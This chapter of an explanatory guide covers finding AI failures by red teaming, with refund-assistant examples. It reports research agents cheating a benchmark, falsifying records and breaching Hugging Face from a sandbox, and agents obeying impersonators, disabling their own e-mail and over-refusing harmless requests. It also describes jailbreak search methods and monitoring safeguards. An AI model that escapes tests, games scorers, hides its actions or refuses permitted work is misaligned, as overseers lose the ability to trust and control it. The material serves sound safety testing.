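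METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These counts are less certain than the general picture because the researchers examined only the period from 7 to 13 July and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material.

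#### Impossible tasks and a mistaken guess about the scorer

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. METR and Redwood found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, in which the flaw could not support the required attack. The benchmark's designers had not intended to include impossible tasks, but they could not always tell in advance which flaws an attacker could use.

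OpenAI already knew that models behave badly when they cannot complete a task. A year earlier, it had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarded the model for reporting what it could not do. The research model's training, by contrast, encouraged persistence and cooperation between agents. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI allowed some of them far more reasoning than its public products allow.

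*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three explanations of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agents wanted the benchmark's solutions. METR found that most joined to learn how the automated scorer worked, hoping to trick it. OpenAI reports that most agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but assumed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised these agents' scores.

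The agents attacked mainly to hide their cheating from the scorer. A team that had imagined them stealing the answers might have locked the answers away and considered the problem solved, without addressing that main reason.

#### Safeguards that OpenAI had but did not use

OpenAI already protected its public products against some of this behaviour, but it had not extended those protections to all internal tests. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. These attempts could become more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's production systems. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, and found that this reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

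Another safeguard was monitoring an agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI had done this for many training runs and most internal coding work, but not for these tests. It concluded that its August monitoring system would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These results are encouraging, but they came after the incident. OpenAI described the experiments with production software and action review as preliminary, and "could fall" does not specify the usual size of the effect. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so testing the August monitor on the July incident cannot show how well the earlier version would have done, or how well either would handle a different failure.

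Only some of these safeguards would have interfered with the test. A filter that blocks attacks would spoil a measurement of how well a model can attack, but a monitor can alert staff without changing the agent's score. If the shop removed the £100 approval rule from a test copy of its assistant to see how often the copy overpaid, leaving that copy connected to the real payment service would be a similar mistake.

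An alert to security staff also helps only if they respond to it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the run continue. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. One team had seen messages in May, and others had investigated them in June. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signs "should" have triggered an earlier response, but used "could" in the technical report it published the same day.

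Models have escaped test boundaries at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. This small number is weak evidence about the risk when a determined agent has an impossible task, because most of the runs may have given the models little reason to leave.

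### Foreseen by researchers, but not planned for

The Hugging Face incident may seem to have been foreseen. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that researchers had worried for years about AI systems escaping human control. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents" had been happening inside the company for a while. There was also a recent, specific warning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had concluded before the incident that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment behind that conclusion, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so the warning had reached the company.

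The objection is right that people had predicted this general kind of failure. Before July, several lists of possible failures already included agents that cheat on tests and leave their sandboxes. But so many people publish warnings about AI that somebody has probably predicted almost any failure, at least in outline. A prediction protects people only after those in charge of a system turn it into a test or guardrail, apply it where the failure could occur, and decide who must act on an alarm.

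OpenAI's failures occurred at different points in that process. The company had worried about misuse of GPT-3 but expected it to take another form. It had written a rule against sycophancy but had no release test to enforce it. By July 2026, it had monitors that could recognise agents breaking out of a test, but it ran them elsewhere. The people who noticed the early signs also did not get the information in time to those who could have stopped the tests.

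These failures need different remedies. A better search for unknown failures might have revealed sooner what people were doing with GPT-3. It would have added little in late May 2026, when one of OpenAI's teams had already seen the agents' messages. Anyone judging a developer therefore needs to ask how it looks for unknown failures and what happens after someone raises a warning.

General warnings also leave out details that matter for designing a guardrail. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators from METR, began work after OpenAI's first disclosure and still had a fundamentally wrong picture of the attack (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had created several others, and that they wanted to steal the answers. The investigators instead found hundreds of separate agents working together. Some risked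 failing their own tasks to help the group, and others tried to falsify the records of their actions.

OpenAI did not need to predict all of these surprises to contain the agents. Khlaaf, who has audited safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that a sandbox connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. This protection does not require anyone to predict what the agents would do with a connection, though it makes some tests slower or harder to run.

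## Testing by people without a script

Disconnecting a system from the internet limits the damage from failures that nobody predicted, but it doesn't reveal what those failures are. One way to find them is to give people access to the system and a broad aim, and let them decide what to try. The shop's owner could ask ten people to spend an afternoon trying to get the refund assistant to do something the owner would regret. They would not see the hazard table or the prepared test e-mails. They would choose each message after reading the last reply, and report whatever seemed wrong to them.

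### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Researchers paid people to look for unknown errors long before chatbots became common. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a test of two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. One flagged web pages with hate speech and the other flagged pages with adult content, so that advertisers could keep their ads off them.

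Checking random pages is a slow way to find the serious errors. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier is right about 95 percent of pages with hate speech and 95 percent of pages without it, a random sample of 20,000 pages will contain about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier will miss about one of them. It will also wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages. Checking only the pages where the classifier is unsure saves time, but its low confidence already marks those pages as possible errors, and the researchers wanted pages where it was confident and wrong.

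The researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that would fool the classifier. Trusted reviewers then checked the submissions. At first the workers waited up to a few hours for a verdict, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Many workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easy to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore set a separate task for each kind of error. They also paid a larger bonus, up to 50 cents a page, when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

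With this design, 27 percent of the pages submitted to the hate-speech classifier exposed an error. In a comparison sample drawn evenly across the classifier's confidence scores, reviewers found errors on 9 percent of pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25 percent and 16 percent. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless. The errors followed patterns that a new classifier could learn, which suggests that the workers had found whole kinds of page that the old one missed.

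These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works. Workers saw the classifier's answer before they decided whether to submit a page, and the figures leave out the pages they tried and dropped. The researchers had also specified the behaviour (passing an offensive page as harmless) and the harm (an advertisement beside it), so the workers were searching only for triggers. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that rewarded people in a similar way for finding images that classifiers got wrong.

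### Testers who decide what counts as harmful

A conversation with a language model has no single right answer, so testers have more to judge. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 online workers in the United States to attack Anthropic's early models and collected 38,961 attempts. The models came in three sizes, each with four levels of protection, and the workers did not know which model they were talking to.

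The instructions asked workers to make the model "behave badly" in an open-ended conversation, and gave a few example topics but no definition of harm. Before starting, each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. After every message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave the model two chances to fail. At the end, the worker rated how successful the attack was from 0 to 4.

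About 50 of the testers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, and some testers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. The researchers could not find out why, because they had collected the data anonymously. Some of the most productive testers added little, because they filled in a template that asked for an insult about one group after another. This was a sensible way to work, since they were paid for each set of five conversations.

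The workers revealed a weakness in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used fixed prompts. In those tests, a model became less toxic when its instructions included examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The same instructions made almost no difference against people who could adapt their attacks. Further training based on human preferences worked better, especially in the largest model, though people could still get harmful replies from it.

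Ganguli and colleagues also knew of failures that the workers had missed. The models had been trained on some computer code, yet none of the nearly 39,000 attacks asked for a malicious program. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that the best-trained model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, and the data contained no attacks of this kind either. The researchers could have suggested attacks involving code, but they had kept the instructions short to encourage creativity.

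### Six agents and twenty researchers

An agent with access to e-mail and files can do damage that a chatbot can't. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let six agents operate freely in a live laboratory for two weeks. The agents used OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and a lasting memory. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual computer, an e-mail account and access to Discord, a group chat service. The agents could run commands on their computers and rewrite their own instructions.

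Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings. Twenty AI researchers tested the agents, and many of them wrote to agents they did not own. The team encouraged the researchers to "break" the agents in any way they could think of. The paper presents eleven case studies, the last of which took place after the two weeks ended.

| What the testers tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked an agent to keep a secret | It disabled its own e-mail client, but the secret stayed in the mailbox |
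| Gave orders to agents they did not own | The agents obeyed most of them, and one handed over a list of 124 e-mails |
| Asked indirectly for private data | An agent refused to give a Social Security number, then sent the whole e-mail containing it |
| Set agents tasks with no natural end | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days |
| Sent large attachments repeatedly | The e-mail server stopped working after ten messages, and the agents had not warned the owner |
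| Asked about politically sensitive news | The model provider's service cut off the answers with an "unknown error" |
| Blamed an agent for naming researchers in public | It deleted the names from its memory and eventually agreed to leave the chat server |
| Impersonated an agent's owner | In a new private chat, the agent accepted a changed display name and deleted its own files |
| Asked one agent to teach another a skill | The two worked around differences between their computers and succeeded |
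| Put new rules in a document that an agent followed | It tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server |
| Impersonated an owner and made a false accusation | The agent e-mailed the accusation to its contacts |

The paper also describes five attempts that did not produce the expected failure. An agent rejected more than 14 variations on hidden instructions and fake administrator commands. Agents also refused to forge a sender's address or alter stored e-mails. When a tester asked two agents for the same suspicious favour, one refused and warned the other, which had already complied.

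In the remaining attempt, a tester claimed to be an agent's real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Two agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. An automatic count of refusals would have recorded a success, but a person reading the conversation could see that this check would fail if the account had really been stolen.

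### How an agent disabled its own e-mail

The case of the secret began as a test of confidentiality. A tester wanted to know what an agent called Ash would do if someone other than its owner entrusted it with a secret.

1. The tester asked Ash to keep a secret and e-mailed it an invented password. Ash agreed, within limits.
2. Ash announced that it would reply only by e-mail, but it posted the reply in a public Discord channel. This revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was.
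3. The tester asked Ash to delete the e-mail. Nobody had set up a tool for deleting messages, so Ash suggested partial solutions.
4. The tester kept pressing. Ash found that it could reset its whole e-mail setup and described this as a "nuclear" option. The tester approved, Ash asked for confirmation, and the tester approved again.
5. Ash carried out the reset, lost access to its e-mail and reported success. The owner then looked in the mailbox on the e-mail provider's website and found the secret message still there. The owner had to reinstall the e-mail software by hand.

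A careful list written beforehand would probably have included the harm, since losing access to e-mail is an obvious risk for somebody who relies on an agent to manage it. It might also have included the behaviour in general terms, such as "deletes or disables something important". The trigger is much harder to imagine because it combined a stranger's secret, an accidental disclosure, a missing tool and a persistent request to tidy up.

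The most obvious written test, which checks that Ash does not disclose the password, would have missed the failure. Many developers require an agent to ask for confirmation before it does anything destructive, but this guardrail would have missed it too, because Ash asked the stranger instead of its owner. A better rule would name the person who has to approve. For the refund assistant, this means a customer's "yes, go ahead" must never count as the employee's approval of a refund over £100.

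### What one counterexample proves

Shapira and colleagues argue that one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, whereas showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. If a developer claims that an agent never lets a stranger destroy its owner's data, a single case in which it does refutes the claim. Twenty people can find such cases even though they can't cover everything that might happen to an agent.

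The team did not try to estimate how often the failures happen, and a single case can't show it. Ash might disable its e-mail in nine out of ten similar conversations or in one out of a thousand. The frequency matters less for a failure that an attacker can trigger on purpose, because the attacker will repeat whatever works, so the owner of the agent that deleted its files has reason to fix the weakness immediately. If an accident depends on several coincidences, the owner would want to know how common it is before paying for an expensive repair.

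A counterexample is also specific to the system tested. Ash lacked a deletion tool because its setup was incomplete, and the team upgraded OpenClaw during the study after finding that scheduled tasks often failed to start. A version with a working deletion tool might never have reached the reset. The case is a reason for other developers to test similar agents, but it doesn't prove that those agents have the same fault.

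The counterexample also has to be real. The study of endless tasks began when two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other, and an alarmed owner shut one down. The researchers later discovered that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. They then tried to cause a loop themselves. In their first attempt, the agent finished its task and stopped. The nine-day exchange came from their fourth attempt, when they told two agents to keep answering each other.

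A failed attack does not prove that a system is safe. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded by opening a new private chat, where the agent no longer had access to its earlier suspicions. If the team had stopped after the first few attempts, it would have wrongly recorded that the agent could resist impersonation.

### What a year of testing changed at Microsoft

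Microsoft's experience shows how open-ended testing can correct a written list. In April 2025, its AI Red Team published a list of ways AI agents can fail. The team based the list partly on tests of Microsoft's own agents, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). But much of the list covered problems the team expected to arise in the future.

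The team then spent a year attacking agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that this confirmed some predictions, disproved others and revealed failures the team had not anticipated. The updated list has seven more categories. In one, an attacker plants misleading information early in a long session, and it distorts the agent's later decisions without triggering an alarm at any step.

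Some of the seven new categories cover technology that had spread since the first list, such as agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, so testers did not discover all seven through testing alone. Microsoft does not specify which failures were unexpected or which predictions were wrong, so outsiders can't judge how good the original list was.

The weakness testers exploited most consistently was in the requirement that a person approve an agent's actions, and it was already on the 2025 list. Some testers sent so many requests that the people approving them stopped reading carefully. Others divided a harmful action into small steps, none of which seemed to need review. At the shop, an employee who approves eighty refunds in a morning may not notice that six went to the same address. The shop had foreseen large false claims, but its £100 rule works only if the employee is paying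 attention.

### Where people are strong and weak

People can object to something that nobody told them to look for. When reviewers labelled a sample of the attacks Ganguli and colleagues had collected, they often needed the label "other", even though they had 20 labels to choose from. People can also judge a reply by its context. For example, a list of e-mail subjects looks harmless until the reader notices that the agent sent it to a stranger. The same ability helped OpenAI's expert testers sense that the sycophantic GPT-4o was slightly off, even though most measurements looked good.

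This judgement is hard to make consistently. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the attacks and compared their ratings with the original tester's. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point rating to success or failure. The workers also attacked the model on subjects they might not have been qualified to judge. Someone without training in chemistry, for example, can't tell whether a model's instructions for making a drug would work.

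Testers with similar backgrounds tend to try similar things. The online workers concentrated on discrimination, insults and violence. The testers in *Agents of Chaos* were all AI researchers, and many of their attacks used impersonation or hidden instructions, which security specialists already know well. Neither group was likely to behave like a confused elderly customer trying to return a purchase.

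Human testing is also expensive and difficult to repeat. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, pay for the whole collection would have come to about $58,000 to $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. Tests of an agent with a lasting memory are especially hard to repeat, because each tester's messages can change how it treats the next person. A second team that sent Ash the same messages a week later would have been testing an agent with different memories.

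Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They found that people in the industry disagree about what "red teaming" means. A claim that "experts red-teamed the model" is therefore of little use unless the developer also explains who the experts were, what they could access and what they tried.

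### Running an open-ended test

The first decision is whom to recruit. Recruiting more people with different backgrounds is usually better than getting many hours from a few, because nobody can tell in advance who will be good at finding failures. Members of Microsoft's red team speak 17 languages between them, which helps them notice harms that depend on local culture. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes using outside specialists to test for dangers in their own fields.

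In July 2026, Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. One of the gifts was $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that no internal team has all the languages and specialist knowledge that testing now requires. The laboratories can spend the money as they like, so they may investigate dangers that Microsoft would not have thought to ask about. It is too early to know what they can find.

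The shop needs a smaller mixture of testers, which might include a former fraud investigator, two people who have worked in customer service, a Welsh speaker and several ordinary shoppers. Some of them should simply try to return something. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* points out that harmless use can also lead to harmful output, and a team of only attackers could miss such failures.

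Testers need access to the whole system, including its tools, memory and approval steps. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will not reveal failures that build up over several steps. The shop should connect the assistant to an imitation payment service and invented customers, and block e-mail to anybody outside the test. Isolating the computer did not contain every effect in *Agents of Chaos*, where Ash wrote about the secret on a public website. Somebody also has to compare the assistant's replies with the actual payments and records, because an agent may report success when it has failed.

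The briefing should explain the system's purpose, the limits of the test and how to stop it. A few examples help people start, but a long list will steer them towards failures the developer already knows. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining free exploration with a list of known attacks. The shop could do this in two rounds, showing testers the hazard table only in the second and asking them what is missing from it. Testers who may see disturbing material should get a warning and be free to avoid subjects that upset them.

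Payment affects what testers look for. A fixed amount per conversation encourages quick, repetitive attempts. The shop could instead pay by the hour and add a bonus for each new failure mode, with a larger bonus if the hazard table doesn't include it and none for rewording an earlier find. Testers may then keep promising ideas to themselves until they can claim the bonus. Splitting it between the person who noticed something odd and the person who worked out the cause could reduce this problem.

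Good records partly make up for poor repeatability. For each attempt, testers should save the full conversation, the system's version and settings, its initial memory and every action it took. They should write down what they expect before they begin, and afterwards what they object to and why. Two other people can then judge the result separately. Testers should also record failed attempts. Shapira and colleagues did not document all of theirs, so nobody can work out how many tries each discovery took.

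## Automated search for cases of a failure already named

A program can try thousands of inputs overnight and record every attempt, but someone first has to give it a way to recognise a failure. In the simplest arrangement, the tester names the behaviour, such as "pays a refund that the rules forbid", and the program searches for inputs that trigger it.

### Rewarding both failure and variety

In the search loop, the judge gives each input x and the target's answer T(x) a score J, here between 0 and 1. The obvious aim is to find the inputs with the highest scores. A search with only this aim tends to find one trick and repeat it, because a repeated success earns as much as a new one. Many methods therefore add a second term:

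total reward = J(x, T(x)) + λ × N(x)

N(x) measures how much x differs from the inputs the search has already tried, from 0 for a copy to 1 for an entirely new input. The tester chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much variety counts compared with success.

Suppose a forged approval note scores 0.9 on average against the refund assistant, and a false claim that a parcel never arrived scores 0.5. With λ at 0, the generator earns most by sending only forged notes. With λ at 0.5, the thousandth forged note, which is no longer novel, earns 0.9, but the first missing-parcel claim earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0, so the generator switches. Once the novelty of these claims drops below 0.8, they earn less than the forged note, and the generator earns most by trying a third kind of attack. If the tester sets λ at 2, however, a novel e-mail about the weather earns 2.0 without making the assistant do anything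 wrong.

### Model-written questions and the loss of variety

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller model flagged offensive replies.

The researchers first prompted Gopher to continue a list of questions to ask somebody. It generated half a million questions, and 3.7 percent of them drew offensive replies, yielding 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test question. They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the classifier's estimated probability that a reply was offensive. To keep the generator from repeating a single question, they added a penalty for drifting from how it wrote before this training.

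With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40 percent of the questions drew an offensive reply. But 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. The rise from 3.7 to 40 percent therefore shows how thoroughly the generator exploited one weakness but is poor evidence of how many weaknesses the chatbot had. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but less likely to draw an offensive reply. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those that paid human testers had written for an earlier study.

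The people and the program still found different things. Thirty-six percent of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of the half million that Gopher wrote before any further training. The program was better at finding innocent questions that drew offensive replies. To find other failures, the researchers had to change the questions and what they checked for. One such search found that the chatbot gave out real hospital telephone numbers as its own.

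Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, traced the repetition to the reward. It paid the generator in full for cases it had already found and gave it no reason to look for new ones. They trained a generator to maximise the average of

R − βD + E + λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂

R is the toxicity of the target's reply, and βD is the penalty for drifting from ordinary language. E is a randomness bonus, larger for inputs the generator was unlikely to write. The last two terms reward novelty. B₁ falls as an input shares more runs of words with earlier inputs, and B₂ falls as its meaning gets closer to theirs.

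A generator can choose at random and still keep repeating the same five tricks. In the experiments, the randomness bonus alone did little for variety. Making the generator's choice of words more random helped somewhat, but much less than the novelty terms, which depend on a record of past attempts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the novelty terms also raised the share of toxic replies, apparently because exploring more widely helped the generator find more effective tricks as well as a greater number of them.

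Hong and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0 percent for it on a standard set of prompts. Using a very small generator, with 137 million parameters, the researchers found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier scored as toxic. Some of the published examples look mild. In one, the model replied that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier gave a 51 percent probability that this was toxic. The reply is a failure, but of a kind the researchers had not named, and the search kept it only because the classifier mislabeled it as toxic.

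### An archive with one best case in each cell

Another way to get variety is to divide the possible inputs into categories and look for a good case in each. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, did this with a grid that crossed ten kinds of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. The search keeps an archive with one prompt in each of the 100 cells and works as follows.

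1. A language model writes a first set of prompts.
2. The program picks a saved prompt at random and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
3. A model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell, first for the kind of harm and then for the style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
4. The target answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful one.

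The judge compares two answers instead of giving each a numerical score, because two successful prompts can both get the top score, and the search could not then rank them.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 of the 100 prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from each of two Llama models, and 98 did so from two less protected models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search moved prompts between cells, and it did worse when it instead rewrote them only within their own cells or wrote every prompt from scratch. A trick that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another.

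The grid does not guarantee variety, because nearly identical prompts can fill several cells. When the researchers removed the similarity check, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but a measure of how much the prompts' wording overlapped also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used 1,200 of the prompts they had found to train one of the Llama models to refuse. On 300 other prompts from the same kind of search, its failure rate dropped from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39 percent of the prompts in the final archive made it fail. A developer who tested the retrained model only on the earlier prompts would have thought the problem was almost solved.

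An archive of this kind can hold only as many prompts as it has cells. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes this limit by keeping every sufficiently good prompt in a cell. The axes are a more serious restriction because the tester fixes them before the search begins.

### A grid for the refund assistant

Even a small grid can be useful. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) searched for poor or biased pictures from an image generator, using 27 combinations of three personal attributes, three professions and three places. Their search first tries combinations from across the whole grid, then makes small changes within an area a person has picked.

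The shop could search for the named behaviour "pays a refund that the rules forbid" using a grid of four types of customer by three types of request. In each round, a program writes one new e-mail for every cell, sends it ten times to a test copy of the assistant and counts the wrong payments. The program keeps the new e-mail if it causes more wrong payments than the one already in the cell. The shop counts a cell as full once its e-mail causes at least five wrong payments out of ten. The table shows each cell's best result after rounds 1, 2 and 3, using invented numbers.

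| Customer | Late return | Missing parcel | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | 0, 1, 5 | 1, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Regular customer | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Gift recipient | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Business buyer | 2, 7, 7 | 0, 1, 8 | 1, 1, 1 |

In round 1, the program writes all twelve e-mails from scratch and fills one cell. A regular customer who is returning something late and mentions many years of loyalty gets a forbidden refund six times out of ten.

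In round 2, the program adapts this e-mail to the other cells. The appeal to loyalty also works for a missing parcel. In the business buyer's version, the buyer instead claims that the shop once agreed to special terms. This works seven times out of ten, so three cells are now full.

In round 3, the program adapts the claim about special terms and fills three more cells, for a total of six out of twelve. Claims about overcharging hardly ever work, perhaps because the assistant can compare them with the price in the order record.

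A search that kept only the highest-scoring e-mail would have returned just the one about the business buyer's missing parcel. With the grid, the staff can see that late returns are a problem for every type of customer. But the six full cells show only two failure modes, since two of the e-mails rely on the appeal to loyalty and four on the supposed agreement. A rule that the assistant must ignore any agreement missing from its records might therefore empty four cells at once.

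The counts also slightly overstate the search's success, because the program keeps lucky results. An e-mail that works 30 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of causing five or more wrong payments in ten tries. The staff should send each saved e-mail another 50 times before relying on its score.

The grid covers only what its axes describe. It has no axis for language or attachments, so nothing directs the program to try Welsh or a forged note. Adding five languages and four kinds of attachment would produce 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 cells and 7,200 test runs over three rounds. A computer can manage that, but somebody has to think of the axes. The tests cannot find the double refund, because it takes two e-mails on the same day and each test consists of one. More axes would not reveal a disclosed address or the dangerous charger either, because the judge counts only wrong payments.

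### Looking for the most likely failure

For some systems, finding realistic failures is more useful than finding varied ones. An engineer testing aircraft software can almost always cause a collision in a simulator by making another pilot fly straight at the aircraft, but learns little from it. *Adaptive stress testing*, a method from aviation, searches for the most likely series of events that ends in a failure.

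Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The failure they named was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled the pilots' manoeuvres. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model based on radar records supplied the probability of each manoeuvre. If p₁ is the probability of the first event, p₂ that of the second and so on, the aim is to maximise

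p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

among the series that end in a near-collision. One series might need three events with a probability of 0.1 each, which gives 0.001. Another might need a single event with a probability of 0.005 and two ordinary ones at 0.9, which gives about 0.004. The second is four times as likely, although it contains the rarest event.

At each step, the program receives the logarithm of the probability as a reward, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. At the end, it receives a bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, and otherwise a penalty equal to their miss distance. The penalty steers the search towards closer encounters before it has found a failure.

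Lee and colleagues chose the manoeuvres using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which treats possible sequences as branches of a tree. It runs more simulations on branches that have done well so far, but still returns to those it has rarely tried. The method only has to control the simulator's random numbers, so it works without access to the system's internals. Repeating the same numbers reproduces a failure exactly.

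The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, conflicting messages led the system to give all three pilots the same instruction, so the aircraft drew closer without separating in height. The developers already knew about this rare fault and were working on it. Many of the other cases involved manoeuvres that pilots rarely make.

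A variant of the method looks for cases in which one system fails and another does not. Starting from 2,700 encounters, it found 28 series of events in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. A search for the reverse, where only TCAS failed, found 39. Before an update, the shop could use the same idea to look for e-mails that the new assistant handles wrongly and the old one handled well.

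*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. It replaced tree search with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures with less computation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used the method to look for errors in the path that flight-management software predicts for an aircraft. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with.

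The method depends on realistic probabilities. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sudden manoeuvres they found are rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive. The shop could work out from old e-mails how often a customer writes twice in one day, but nobody has comparable figures for everything people might ask a general-purpose model. The method is also unreliable for deliberate attacks, which do not follow ordinary frequencies.

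### Starting from a description of the failure

Language models fail on ordinary requests as well as on attacks. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) suspected that models pick up accidental associations from their training data. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, for instance, a model may answer any formally worded question with code. They built SURF, a tool that takes a written description of an unwanted behaviour and searches for cases of it.

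SURF works with *attributes* of prompts, such as "is in Russian" or "restricts the answer to yes or no". A language model extracted a large set of them from an open training dataset. Each round typically uses 360 prompts. For each prompt, the program draws up to five attributes, and a model writes a prompt that has them all. The target answers each prompt, and a judge scores the answer from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is a clear failure. The program saves the highest-scoring prompts and weights each attribute by the total score of the saved prompts that contain it. In the next round, it draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

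Suppose the saved prompts score 90, 80 and 40. Financial vocabulary appears in the first two, a request for code in the first and third, and Dutch only in the third. Adding the scores for each attribute gives weights of 170, 130 and 40, so the next round draws financial vocabulary half the time, a request for code 38 percent of the time and Dutch 12 percent. SURF has no reward for novelty, so its variety comes from about 15 separate runs, which tend to converge on different attributes.

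The table gives the percentage of the 75 final prompts in each search that produced the unwanted behaviour.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
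| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |

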